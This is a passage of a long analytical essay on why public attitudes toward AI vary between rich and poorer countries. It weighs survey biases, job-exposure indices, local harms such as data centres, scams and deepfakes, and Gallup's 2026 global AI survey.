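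That seems plausible if people are thinking of hospitals and schools when they answer one question, and of fraud or their own jobs when they answer the other. Public First's result and Pew's would then both be roughly right, but neither alone would be a good measure of how Brazilians feel about AI. Brazil counts as evidence for or against the distance explanation depending on which question is used, so a researcher should choose the question before looking at the answers.

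### Southeast Asia and the Philippines

Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), which draws on Ipsos' data, ranks Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic in the world, naming Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore. Ipsos didn't survey the Philippines, which had the highest concern in the ISSP on all three of its questions about AI, so the two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Ipsos also warns that its samples in the four named countries are unrepresentative. One of the findings that Stanford HAI highlights, that people expect AI to change their lives profoundly, isn't obviously optimistic.

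Indonesia is a better test because several pollsters have surveyed it. In Pew's 2025 survey, Indonesians were close to the median, with 32% mainly concerned and 14% mainly excited. In YouGov's survey, they were more likely than people anywhere else surveyed to call themselves cautious (34%), though at least a quarter called themselves optimistic. So even in a country that Ipsos surveys, Southeast Asia's reputation for optimism depends partly on whom Ipsos samples and what it asks.

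The ISSP's wording may skew answers in the opposite direction, because its question about jobs mentions a threat and no benefit. A Filipino who expects AI to take her cousin's job but double her own salary can't report the expected raise.

### Agreeing with everything

Someone who agrees with statements out of habit will agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. If such people are more common in poorer countries, a survey made up of positive statements will make those countries look more optimistic than they are.

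Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and the general size of this effect is fairly well known. In *Survey Research*, a 1999 review of research on questionnaires, the psychologist Jon Krosnick reported that across ten studies an average of 52% of people agreed with a statement, while only 42% disagreed with its opposite. The two figures should be about the same if people respond only to the content. He put the average effect at around ten percentage points and noted that the tendency is more common among people with less education. Online panels in poorer countries may therefore be less affected than face-to-face surveys, because panel members have more schooling.

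A simple model shows what the habit does to Ipsos' figures. If a share *a* of people agree with everything, and a share *p* of the rest sincerely agree with a statement, then

$$\text{observed agreement} = a + (1-a)\,p$$

If 50% of people in two countries sincerely agree with a statement, but 5% of respondents in one country and 20% in the other agree with everything, the survey would show 52.5% agreement in the first and 60% in the second. The 7.5-point gap would not reflect any difference in sincere opinion.

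Asking people about opposite statements helps reveal habitual agreement, which raises both figures by a similar amount. Ipsos' statements about excitement and nervousness are close to opposites, and the two percentages add up to 91 in Britain and 101 in the average country. If nobody in Britain agrees out of habit, and habitual agreement elsewhere accounts for the whole difference, the model puts the share of people who agree out of habit in the average country (*a*) at about 9%, close to Krosnick's estimate. Correcting for this lowers excitement there from 51% to 46% and its lead over Britain from 22 points to 17, so habitual agreement would explain about a quarter of the lead. It may well explain less, since people elsewhere could have more mixed feelings.

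The regional pattern also counts against acquiescence as the main explanation, since people in the more excited regions were less nervous.

Acquiescence doesn't explain Filipinos' answers either, because the ISSP's answer scales run in opposite directions. A high answer means more worry on the question about jobs but more comfort on the questions about driverless cars and robotic surgery. People who tended to give high answers whatever the question would look worried about jobs but comfortable with the cars and the surgery. Filipinos were worried about jobs and uncomfortable with the cars and the surgery, so their answers seem to reflect their actual views.

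### Strong answers and moderate ones

Some people choose the ends of a scale more readily than others, whatever the topic. Pew's questions about trust allow a rough check of this. Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate AI, and offered two strong answers ("a lot of trust" and "no trust at all") and two moderate ones. Averaged across the questions, 56% of Indians who chose one of the four answers chose a strong one, compared with 24% in Japan and South Korea. The average was 42% in the nine middle-income countries and 36% in the 16 high-income ones.

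Some of this is real conviction, since Indians have particular reasons to distrust China. But the contrast between India and East Asia is large, and it matters whenever a pollster splits a long scale into groups. Bautista and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 10 and counted people as uncomfortable with driverless cars if they chose 0 to 3, and in the middle if they chose 4 to 6. Two mildly uneasy people might therefore fall into different groups, with one choosing 4 because they prefer moderate answers and the other choosing 1 because they prefer strong ones. The unusual calm of respondents in Japan and South Korea in the ISSP may partly reflect a preference for moderate answers, and the high figures for the Philippines could partly reflect a preference for strong ones.

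Pew's main question about AI avoids most of this because it has no strong and weak versions of each answer. Researchers who need a longer scale can use anchoring vignettes, in which respondents read about an imaginary person, such as a clerk whose firm has just bought software that does half her work, and rate how worried she should be. If people in one country give her an 8 and people in another give her a 5, the researchers can use that difference to adjust respondents' ratings of their own worry.

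### Translating "AI" and "nervous"

Translation can shift an entire country's results. In Brazilian Portuguese, the obvious translation of "nervous" is *nervoso*, which often means irritable or angry, so a Brazilian who feels uneasy about AI might say it doesn't make her *nervosa*. The usual Spanish and Portuguese translation of "concerned", *preocupado*, also means "worried". A Brazilian survey using these words could find less nervousness and more concern than an English one among people with the same feelings. Ipsos' results for Latin America and Pew's for Brazil differ in roughly this way.

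Surveys also describe AI differently. Before asking about AI, Pew described it to respondents as something that learns to do human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures. The ISSP asked about machines, computer programs and AI together, and tied them to job losses. Someone who first hears AI described as a tool for recognising pictures has less to fear than someone who first hears that it takes jobs.

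To measure the effect of translation directly, researchers would need to give bilingual people the same question in different languages. Comparing countries that share a language is an easier check. Spain is much richer than Mexico or Argentina, but in Pew's survey 39% of people in Spain were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 35% in Mexico and 39% in Argentina. Concern hardly varies with income among the three, though three countries are too few to show that translation creates the income gradient elsewhere.

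### People who don't answer, and people who perhaps shouldn't

The higher share of non-answers in Pew's middle-income countries (12% on average, compared with 3% in rich ones) may reflect the interview method rather than a lack of knowledge. Pew interviewed face to face in all nine middle-income countries but in only one rich one, Israel, where 16% gave no answer. The average in the other 15 rich countries was 2%.

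Nearly all the American respondents answered online, where the only way to express no opinion was to skip the question. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records "no answer" when online respondents leave a question blank and when telephone respondents refuse or say they don't know. Leaving a question blank probably feels less natural than telling an interviewer "I don't know", so many people without an opinion may have chosen "equally concerned and excited" instead.

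Pew's questions about trust support this, because they offered "not sure" as an option. When Pew asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI, an average of 11% in the rich countries and 14% in the middle-income ones chose "not sure". In Japan, 21% were not sure about trust, while only 1% gave no answer about their feelings. The questions are different, but the gap between rich and middle-income countries nearly disappears on the trust question, which suggests that it was partly a product of how Pew recorded uncertainty.

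Conversely, many people give an opinion about AI even though they have never heard of it. In Indonesia, 43% had heard nothing about AI, but only 5% declined to say how its increased use made them feel. So at least 38% said how they felt about a technology they had just learned of from the interviewer. The table gives this minimum for several countries.

| Country | Had heard nothing about AI | Gave no answer about their feelings | Minimum who answered without having heard of AI |
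|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 49% | 10% | 39% |
| Indonesia | 43% | 5% | 38% |
| Brazil | 30% | 5% | 25% |
| South Korea | 21% | 1% | 20% |
| Nigeria | 32% | 20% | 12% |
| India | 35% | 26% | 9% |
| United States | 5% | 1% | 4% |

The average minimum is 22% in the middle-income countries and 8% in the rich ones. Some of these people may have had a genuine reaction to the description, but others were probably being polite, and a different description could have produced different answers. A pollster could address this by offering "I haven't heard enough to say" in every country and type of interview, and by publishing results with and without the people who choose it.

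Non-answers also make the gradient less certain. In the average middle-income country, 31.6% of people were mainly concerned, but the share would be about 44% if everyone who didn't answer were also mainly concerned. In the average rich country, it would rise from 36% to 39%. Depending on the views of people who didn't answer, rich countries could therefore be anywhere from 8 points more concerned than middle-income ones to 7 points less. Neither extreme is likely, but this range is wider than the measured gap between the two groups.

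### Speaking freely

Several optimistic publics live under authoritarian governments, where people may not tell a pollster what they think. Vietnam, a one-party state, came second in Public First's poll. In YouGov's survey, Hong Kong had the largest share of optimists (33%) and the United Arab Emirates had the second-largest share of excited people (21%). Talking about AI is less dangerous than talking about the ruler, but where the state has made AI a national project, calling it harmful can sound like criticism of the state.

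Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people are hiding. They show half the respondents, say, three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "The government is wrong to promote AI". If the first group agree with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, then about 40% agree with the sensitive one, although nobody was asked directly whether they do.

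The gap between direct questions and list experiments varies greatly. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments to estimate that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin in 2015, within ten points of the share who said so when asked directly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that over 90% of respondents supported the Chinese Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70% did in list experiments. Both studies measured support for the government itself, so they probably overstate how much people would hide their views on AI.

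List experiments have a high price in precision. With 1,000 respondents split into two groups, and answers that vary by about 0.9 statements from person to person, the margin of error is

$$1.96 \times 0.9 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{500} + \tfrac{1}{500}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question. For a difference between two countries it is about 16 points. The method could therefore reveal concealment on the Chinese scale, but it would be no use for measuring a gap of five points.

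Fear of the government probably doesn't explain much of the income gradient. Leaving out Vietnam, the three most hopeful countries in Public First's poll are Nigeria, India and Brazil, where voters can and do vote governments out. People in poorer countries also don't seem to approve of every authority they are asked about. Pew found that 79% of Nigerians trust the United States to regulate AI and 79% trust China, but only 46% trust Nigeria.

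### How much of the gradient is left

On Pew's general question, leaving out people who didn't answer cuts the gap in concern between rich and middle-income countries from nearly five points to two. Among people who answered, net sentiment is −21 in the average rich country and −17 in the average middle-income one. With only 25 countries, even the remaining two-point gap in concern could be due to chance.

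The gaps in online panels are larger and need more correction. If a poorer country leads a rich one by 20 points in excitement about AI, an unrepresentative sample could account for five to ten of those points, judging by the calculations for Brazil and India, and habitual agreement for about five more. That leaves five to ten points, or a quarter to a half of the original gap. This estimate is rough because it uses differences from one country to correct another and assumes that the two errors add up. It could be too low if Pew's middle option hides real differences, as the British figures suggest.

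Findings about job expectations look more reliable. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Lippert's account of the same survey contrasts job losses with job growth, so a tendency to agree with survey statements would have little effect, and Pew doesn't rely on volunteer panels. Non-answers could still exaggerate the difference. But the gradient is clearer for job expectations than for general feelings about AI, which matters because the distance explanation is largely about jobs.

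## Exposure to job loss and other harms

If distance from harm makes people optimistic about AI, workers whose jobs AI could do should be more worried than other workers. Economists have scored nearly every occupation for its exposure to AI, so survey researchers can test this.

### How economists score a job

Most exposure scores start from a list of what people in an occupation do. Researchers rate how well AI could handle each item and then average the ratings. In an index from 2021, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans rated abilities such as written comprehension and manual dexterity, which they took from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. An occupation *k* gets the score

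$$E_k = \frac{\sum_j A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_j L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}$$

where *A* is how closely ability *j* is related to what AI can do, *L* is the level of that ability the occupation needs, and *I* is its importance there. Suppose comprehension has an *A* of 0.9 and dexterity 0.2. If level times importance is 20 for comprehension and 5 for dexterity in a clerk's job, and the reverse in a roofer's, the clerk scores 0.76 and the roofer 0.34.

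*The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Demombynes, Langbein and Weber, 2025) applies this index to labour force surveys covering about 3 million workers in 25 countries. It rescales the index to run from 0 (dancers) to 100 (financial managers), with bus drivers at about 50 and payroll clerks at 95. The average worker scored 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries, 49 in upper-middle-income countries and 62 in the United States. Countries with similar incomes can still differ a lot. Among lower-middle-income countries, Tanzania scored 39 and Mongolia 54.

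Exposure to AI can help workers or threaten them, so the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has tried to separate the two kinds. The IMF (2024) estimates that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed. AI would probably complement the worker in 27% of jobs and is less likely to in the other 33%. In emerging markets, the figures are 16% and 24%. Advanced economies are therefore 20 points higher in overall exposure, but only 9 points higher in the more threatening kind. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, was still citing 60% for advanced economies and 40% for the world in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

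The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, has an index that scores exposure to AI for nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's classification of occupations. An occupation is a candidate for automation if nearly all of its tasks score high. If the scores vary, AI is more likely to assist the worker, who still has many other tasks to do. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses this index to estimate that about 32% of jobs are exposed in high-income countries and 15% in low-income ones. It attributes most of the gap to jobs at risk of automation, whereas in the IMF's figures slightly more than half of the gap comes from jobs that AI would complement. Both institutions find that rich countries are more exposed, but they disagree on whether a much larger share of jobs there is at risk of automation.

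| Estimate | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 (Demombynes and colleagues) | 62 | 49 | 44 | 37 |
| Share of jobs exposed (IMF) | 60% | 40% | 40% | 26% |
| Share of jobs exposed (ILO, 2025) | 34% | 25% | 20% | 11% |
| Share of jobs exposed (Gmyrek and colleagues) | 32% | – | – | 15% |

The IMF groups countries differently, so its 40% covers emerging markets as a whole.

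All these estimates probably overstate exposure in poorer countries, because they assume that people with the same job title do the same work everywhere. Gmyrek and colleagues find that workers in developing countries do much less analytical work, even in highly exposed occupations. *Workers' Exposure to AI Across Development Stages* (Lewandowski, Madoń and Park, 2025) adjusted for such differences in 108 countries and found exposure about 0.8 US standard deviations lower in low-income countries. The Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia (2026) raises the same concern about applying these measures to Asian labour markets.

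That correction supports the distance explanation, since it puts poorer countries even further from AI, but another finding by Gmyrek and colleagues weakens it. In poor countries, workers whose jobs AI could automate usually have internet access, while many of those it could assist don't. Disruption at work may therefore arrive before the productivity gains, the opposite of what defenders of the distance explanation would expect. They can still point to the benefits people get by phone, regardless of what happens in offices.

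### Do more exposed countries worry more?

Nobody seems to have published a good test of whether exposure predicts worry across countries once income is held constant. It would be hard to pass. The relevant quantity is a partial correlation, which measures how closely worry (*w*) follows exposure (*e*) among countries with the same income (*y*):

$$r_{we\cdot y} = \frac{r_{we} - r_{wy}\,r_{ey}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{wy}^2)(1-r_{ey}^2)}}$$

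In Pew's 2025 survey, the correlation between income and concern was about 0.3. In Murugan and colleagues' data, the correlation between income and exposure is about 0.88. With 25 countries, the partial correlation between exposure and concern, controlling for income, has to reach about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Exposure's separate effect would therefore be detectable only if its raw correlation with concern were at least about 0.45, or 1.5 times that of income. This is only a rough guide, since it combines figures from different sets of countries.

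Results from individual countries don't establish whether exposure to job loss makes people more worried about AI either. In a 2023 survey of 18 markets, YouGov found that worry about AI replacing jobs was highest in India, at 76%, compared with 57% overall. India has a low exposure score, but online panels there reach mainly city dwellers, many of whom have office jobs that AI could do. The result could reflect those respondents' exposure rather than their country's.

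In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed answers given by 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023, and found that 63% agreed that robots or AI threatened jobs. The question was about jobs in general in 2017, the respondent's job or a relative's in 2018, and only the respondent's own job in later years. Even so, fear of automation was common in middle-income countries before most people there had tried a chatbot. Brazilians were more likely than people in the other countries to choose either extreme, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree".

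### Do exposed workers worry more?

Comparing workers within a country is fairer, because they share a language, a government and much of their news.

American workers in more exposed occupations see a somewhat higher risk of losing their jobs to AI. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The answers averaged 21% in more exposed occupations and 16% in less exposed ones. They surveyed about 25,000 people between December 2024 and March 2026, but until the last wave they didn't ask this question of people who don't use AI at work.

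*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Among white-collar workers, 40% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Some of that gap may come from India, whose online sample was 84% white-collar and unusually worried about automation. If Indian respondents in both groups were 20 percentage points more likely than other respondents to give this answer, that alone would produce about 3 points of the gap.

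A British survey without that problem shows a similar gap. The polling firm Opinium did the fieldwork in April 2026 for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026) reports that 45% of graduates worried about AI replacing them, compared with 34% of non-graduates. A degree is only an indirect measure of exposure, but graduates do hold more of the exposed jobs.

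A third kind of evidence measures a job's exposure by how people use AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) defines exposure as the share of a job's tasks for which people use Claude. For every 10 percentage points of exposure, the share of workers who felt their job was threatened rose by 1.3 points. The most exposed quarter mentioned the threat three times as often as the least exposed quarter. The respondents were Claude users who volunteered. Nobody asked them directly whether they felt threatened, so Claude inferred this, along with many of their occupations, from what they said.

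Exposed workers seem to know that they are exposed, but only roughly. Jacobs describes a "complete alignment" between the occupations where people feel threatened and those where AI could do most, but 57% of the white-collar workers in his survey thought replacement was unlikely. When I use his two broad groups as a measure of exposure, the correlation with feeling threatened is about 0.11, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in answers. A finer measure would probably show a stronger correlation. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, also found a correlation between British workers' expectations and experts' scores of job exposure, but education, gender, age and sector mattered too. In their representative sample, 24% expected to lose from AI and 10% expected to gain.

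Some evidence shows the opposite pattern. The University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security* reports a YouGov survey of more than 11,000 adults in eight European countries, in which working-class people were more likely to see generative AI as a threat to their job security. In Britain the gap was 58% to 32%, more than twice the gap between graduates and non-graduates in the King's survey, and in the opposite direction. Cremaschi and colleagues also found more fear among less educated Latin Americans.

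The difference in questions may explain part of the conflict. The European respondents chose between threat, opportunity and both, while Jacobs asked only how likely replacement was. A lawyer who expects AI to change half her work can see that as an opportunity and still think her job is at risk. A warehouse worker may think AI is unlikely to replace him soon but expect no benefit from it, and he may have less money to live on if he is wrong. People with more exposure seem to expect larger changes, while education and income affect whether they expect to gain overall.

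These groups also differ in their experience with AI, and the effect of that experience is disputed. Hartley and colleagues found more fear among people who used AI for longer each week, but *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), a British experiment, found that trying AI didn't make people feel more at risk.

The pattern among women fits the exposure explanation better, though other explanations could also fit. Demombynes and colleagues found that women are more exposed than men, especially in high- and upper-middle-income countries, where they hold many of the clerical jobs. In the European survey, 41% of British women saw AI as a threat to their job security, compared with 34% of men. But Social Europe reports that women were more negative about AI in all nine countries of another survey, and suggests that deepfakes and online harassment may be the reason.

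Differences in the mix of jobs could explain part of the income gradient. The share of workers in office and knowledge jobs is 47 percentage points higher in the United States than in India. If white-collar workers are 12 points more likely than other workers to feel threatened, that difference would make American workers five or six points more likely than Indian workers to fear for their jobs. That is about the size of the raw gap in concern between rich and middle-income countries in Pew's 2025 survey. But general concern about AI depends on many things besides one's own job, so the effect on Pew's question should be smaller, perhaps two or three points. An effect of that size is far too small to explain the 20-point gaps in some online polls.

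Exposed workers may also be worrying about job losses that haven't happened yet. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job postings in exposed occupations. The fear has some basis, since *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026) linked the spread of AI skills to lower employment in exposed occupations that AI doesn't complement. Still, the distance explanation can't easily account for why so many exposed workers are afraid if it includes only harm they have already suffered.

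### "Other people's jobs"

In these surveys, people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs in general than about their own jobs. In YouGov's 2025 survey of Western countries, between 45% and 66% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 16% to 27% of workers were afraid for their current job. In Britain, the King's survey found that seven in ten people worried about the economic effects of AI job losses (Desmarais, 2026, *Mass unemployment, civil unrest*), but 55% of workers weren't worried about their own jobs. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of earlier polls from North America and Europe.

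The two answers can both be right, so giving both isn't necessarily denial. If 100 workers all believe that AI will eliminate 20 of their jobs and create none, each should predict net job losses and put their own risk at 20%. A person with an 80% chance of keeping her job can reasonably say she isn't afraid of losing it. Hartley and colleagues found that American workers put their own risk at 20% on average.

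The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, makes a related point about a Pew survey of employed adults. About three in four expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about a third expected a major impact on themselves. Calling them biased would require knowing their true risk, which nobody knows yet. Pollsters could at least check whether the answers are consistent by asking for two percentages, the share of jobs like the respondent's that will disappear and the chance that the respondent's own job will be one of them.

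News may explain why the two judgements differ so much. In "The Mass Media and Judgments of Risk" (1984), Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook argued that news reports change people's sense of how dangerous the world is more than their sense of their own danger. For example, a dentist who reads about layoffs at software companies learns something about the economy but very little about the risk to their own job.

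This is a problem for the simplest version of the distance explanation, in which people generalise from their own risk. Most optimism questions ask about society or daily life, and people are often much gloomier about society than about their own prospects, so even many people in safe jobs are pessimistic about AI. A defender of the distance explanation would have to argue instead that layoffs also frighten people whose own jobs are safe.

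Even that doesn't work everywhere. Jacobs found that workers in Britain and the United States thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, but workers in Denmark and India thought the opposite. Denmark is rich, and 65% of the Danish workers surveyed had white-collar jobs, compared with 70% of the British. Yet the Danes were positive about AI's effect on the economy (a net score of +24), while the British were strongly negative about its effect on jobs (−36). The two questions differ, but exposure to AI can't explain much of the contrast, because the two countries have such similar jobs. Denmark's generous support for people who lose their jobs might explain more of it.

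Other harms may feel nearer than job loss. In Ipsos' *Why do we worry so much about AI?*, a researcher offers a "pet theory" that Americans worry because AI's harms feel close and its big benefits feel remote. Americans in Ipsos' survey tended to see reduced privacy and increased government surveillance as near and important, and new medical treatments and new jobs as further off or less important. If the theory is right, pessimism depends on how distant both the harms and the benefits feel.

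### Data centres and driverless cars

Data centres bring noise, power lines and perhaps higher electricity bills to people who may never use the AI they run. In a 2025 poll by Heatmap, a climate news site, only 44% of Americans said they would support one near their home. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In Prince William County, Virginia, the county board's chair, Ann Wheeler, backed a huge data centre development and lost her party's 2023 primary to a candidate who opposed it.

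But someone can oppose a data centre because of its noise and still be optimistic about AI. To find out whether living near one changes people's view of AI, researchers could borrow a method from Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti, who in 2010 compared American counties that won a large factory with the runners-up. The runners-up had also appealed to the company, so they made a better comparison than counties chosen at random. Pollsters could do the same with data centres if developers revealed their shortlists.

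At least some people who live near driverless cars seem to come to favor them. In *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles* (2019), Praveena Penmetsa and colleagues studied a survey of cyclists and pedestrians in Pittsburgh, where companies were testing such cars. Those who had encountered one on the road expected greater safety benefits than those who hadn't. In San Francisco, 67% of voters supported robotaxis in a 2025 poll by GrowSF, a local political group. In a 2021 national Pew survey, only 26% of Americans thought widespread use of driverless cars would be good for society. The two polls asked different questions in different years, and San Franciscans aren't typical Americans. Some people in the city also oppose the cars, and a crowd set fire to a Waymo robotaxi in Chinatown in 2024.

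People who live far from driverless cars can still be uneasy about them. The ISSP survey found Filipinos who would be uncomfortable riding in one, and very few of them can have seen one on the street.

Living near robotaxis may affect attitudes differently from living near a data centre because people near robotaxis can ride in them, while people near a data centre hear its noise but get the same chatbot as everyone else. "Nearness" covers both closeness to a benefit and closeness to a harm, which could have opposite effects.

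### Calm near the hazard

Psychologists had studied whether people near a hazard worry more long before chatbots existed, and the answer isn't consistent.

After the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China, which killed about 70,000 people, Shu Li and colleagues surveyed 2,262 residents of devastated and undamaged areas. In *Psychological Typhoon Eye in the 2008 Wenchuan Earthquake* (2009), they reported that residents were less concerned about safety and health the closer they were to the worst damage. They named the pattern after the calm at the centre of a typhoon. In 2015, Rui Zheng and colleagues found a similar pattern around lead and zinc mines in China, where the people most involved in mining feared its risks least.

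In the United States, the September 11 attacks had the opposite effect. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues found in 2003 that people who lived within 100 miles of the World Trade Center thought they were in more danger from terrorism than people farther away did.

People who live near a hazard such as a mine may be calm about it for several reasons. Those who were more frightened may have moved away. Those who stay may depend on the mine for their wages and find it uncomfortable to believe that it is harmful. They may also know more about it and have learned that most days nothing happens. These explanations don't apply much to a terrorist attack, because people don't choose to live near one or earn their wages from it.

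AI resembles the mine in some ways. A programmer can earn more by using it, gets used to its mistakes, and may have chosen her job because she likes new technology. These factors could offset some of the fear that comes with exposure, which might be one reason the differences between occupations are so small. They could also help explain South Koreans' unusually low concern. But if calm among people near AI counts as evidence of a typhoon eye and worry counts as evidence for the distance explanation, no result could count against both. For a fair test, researchers would need to specify beforehand who profits from AI, who can leave an exposed job, and who can do neither, which is the group for whom the distance explanation is most plausible.

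### Harms that have already reached poorer countries

Poorer countries are further from AI's threat to office jobs, but they aren't far from all of its harms.

Some of the harm comes from making AI. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train its systems to recognise such material. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that a Kenyan doctor had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi and were part of a lawsuit.

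Fraud reaches many more people. In 2023, the security firm McAfee asked 7,054 adults in seven countries about voice-cloning scams. In India, the only one of these countries that wasn't rich, 47% said they or someone they knew had experienced one, compared with an average of 25%. McAfee sells protection against such scams, and its Indian respondents were online and probably better off than most Indians. People also can't always tell whether a voice on the phone was cloned. Still, if the figures are roughly right, urban Indians are closer to this harm than Germans or Americans, and they are among the most hopeful people in the world about AI.

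Many of the people forced to commit fraud also come from poorer countries. The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal groups might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to run online scams. The UN's drugs and crime office has since reported that such groups are adopting deepfakes.

Deepfakes are also used to attack politicians. Before Bangladesh's election in January 2024, a fabricated video showed the opposition politician Rumeen Farhana in a bikini. Such a video could do far more damage to a politician in a conservative Muslim country than to one in Denmark.

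A defender of the distance explanation could reply that a harm can change people's opinion of AI only if they know AI was involved. Many of the Indians and Kenyans in Pew's 2025 survey had never heard of AI, and a woman who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice may blame the caller, the bank or the police. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the theory, because optimism would then depend on whether people connect harms with AI. A country could be optimistic about AI while AI was harming its people.

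Workers in poorer countries also have less to fall back on when they lose a good job, so although fewer of them are exposed, each has more to lose. Gmyrek and colleagues point out that clerical jobs make up a large share of skilled jobs in these countries, and that such jobs were how many women in today's rich countries entered paid work.

Some people in war zones are the most directly exposed to AI's harms. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that armed drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya, possibly without a human operator choosing the targets. In 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that an Israeli military system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In Pew's 2025 survey, Israelis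 were the most excited about AI of any public surveyed, but the survey didn't cover Gaza.

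## Knowledge and use of AI

Singaporeans use AI heavily and are hopeful about it, but Americans and Canadians also use it more than people in most countries and are among the most worried. Learning about AI and using it could still make individuals more comfortable with it, so researchers need to compare people within the same country as well as between countries.

### The Gallup and Microsoft survey

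Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. It asked whether they were aware of AI, how often they used it, whether they trusted it to give accurate information, what effect they expected it to have, and how it made them feel. Gallup plans to cover about 140 countries eventually, and Begeek notes that India, Australia and Malaysia are not yet included.

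In the median country, 81% of adults were aware of AI and 43% had ever used it, according to Gil (2026), in *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI*. Gault's figure of 43% for daily use must be a mistake, because the highest share in any country was 46%, in Singapore. ABC Color's *Un estudio global revela que la mayoría aún no usa IA* (2026) likewise reports that 57% had never used AI. Daily use was 37% in Israel, 35% in China, 23% in the United States and 19% in Brazil, according to RedUSERS's *La IA despierta más optimismo que pesimismo* (2026), and 1% in Malawi.

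Gallup tested its questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, as Lau and Nugroho describe in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. When interviewers asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, many refused to choose, and one Indian woman said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup therefore asked a separate yes-or-no question about each emotion. It also dropped an abstract definition of AI that confused people and instead named common uses and tools that people in each country would know.

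People who have never heard of AI skip the questions about attitudes toward it, which leaves few respondents in some countries. Only 12% of adults in Malawi had heard of AI, so 1,000 interviews there produce about 120 people who answer these questions, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом* that, among adults who were aware of AI, a median of 72% felt at least one positive emotion about it and 41% felt at least one negative one. These figures add up to 113%, so at least roughly one in eight of these adults in a typical country felt both. Positive emotions were most common in China (90%), Singapore (89%) and Kenya (87%).

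Optimists about what AI would do for their country also outnumbered pessimists in 29 of the 37 countries, though Chalfant reports that they were a majority in only 18. Gil reports that 93% of people in China, 91% in Vietnam and 77% in Singapore thought AI would mostly help, while RedUSERS puts Singapore at 69%. The share in the United States was 36%.

Trust was much lower, though people can expect AI to help their country a great deal and still check everything a chatbot tells them. In the median country, 36% trusted AI completely or a lot to give accurate information, and only Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria had a majority who did.

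Negative emotions were more common than positive ones in only three of the 37 countries: the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, suggested to Gault that people already living with a lot of worry and stress may bring it to their view of AI. That seems likely for Palestinians, who answered in the aftermath of a devastating war, but Gallup's data can't separate feelings about AI from feelings about everything else.

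Egypt is harder to explain. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* lists it among six emerging economies whose people were consistently positive about AI. But Egyptians (35%) and Bangladeshis (34%) were slightly less hopeful than Americans about what AI would do for their country. Both countries are far poorer than the United States, so if the distance explanation is right, their people should be among the more relaxed about AI.

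### The worried West

Seven of the eight countries with the largest shares of people who said AI made them feel worried were rich Western ones: the United States (74%), the Netherlands (67%), Canada (64%), the United Kingdom (63%), New Zealand (61%), Ireland (60%) and Malta (57%). On average, 29% of people in these seven countries use AI every day, compared with 17% in the other 30 countries.

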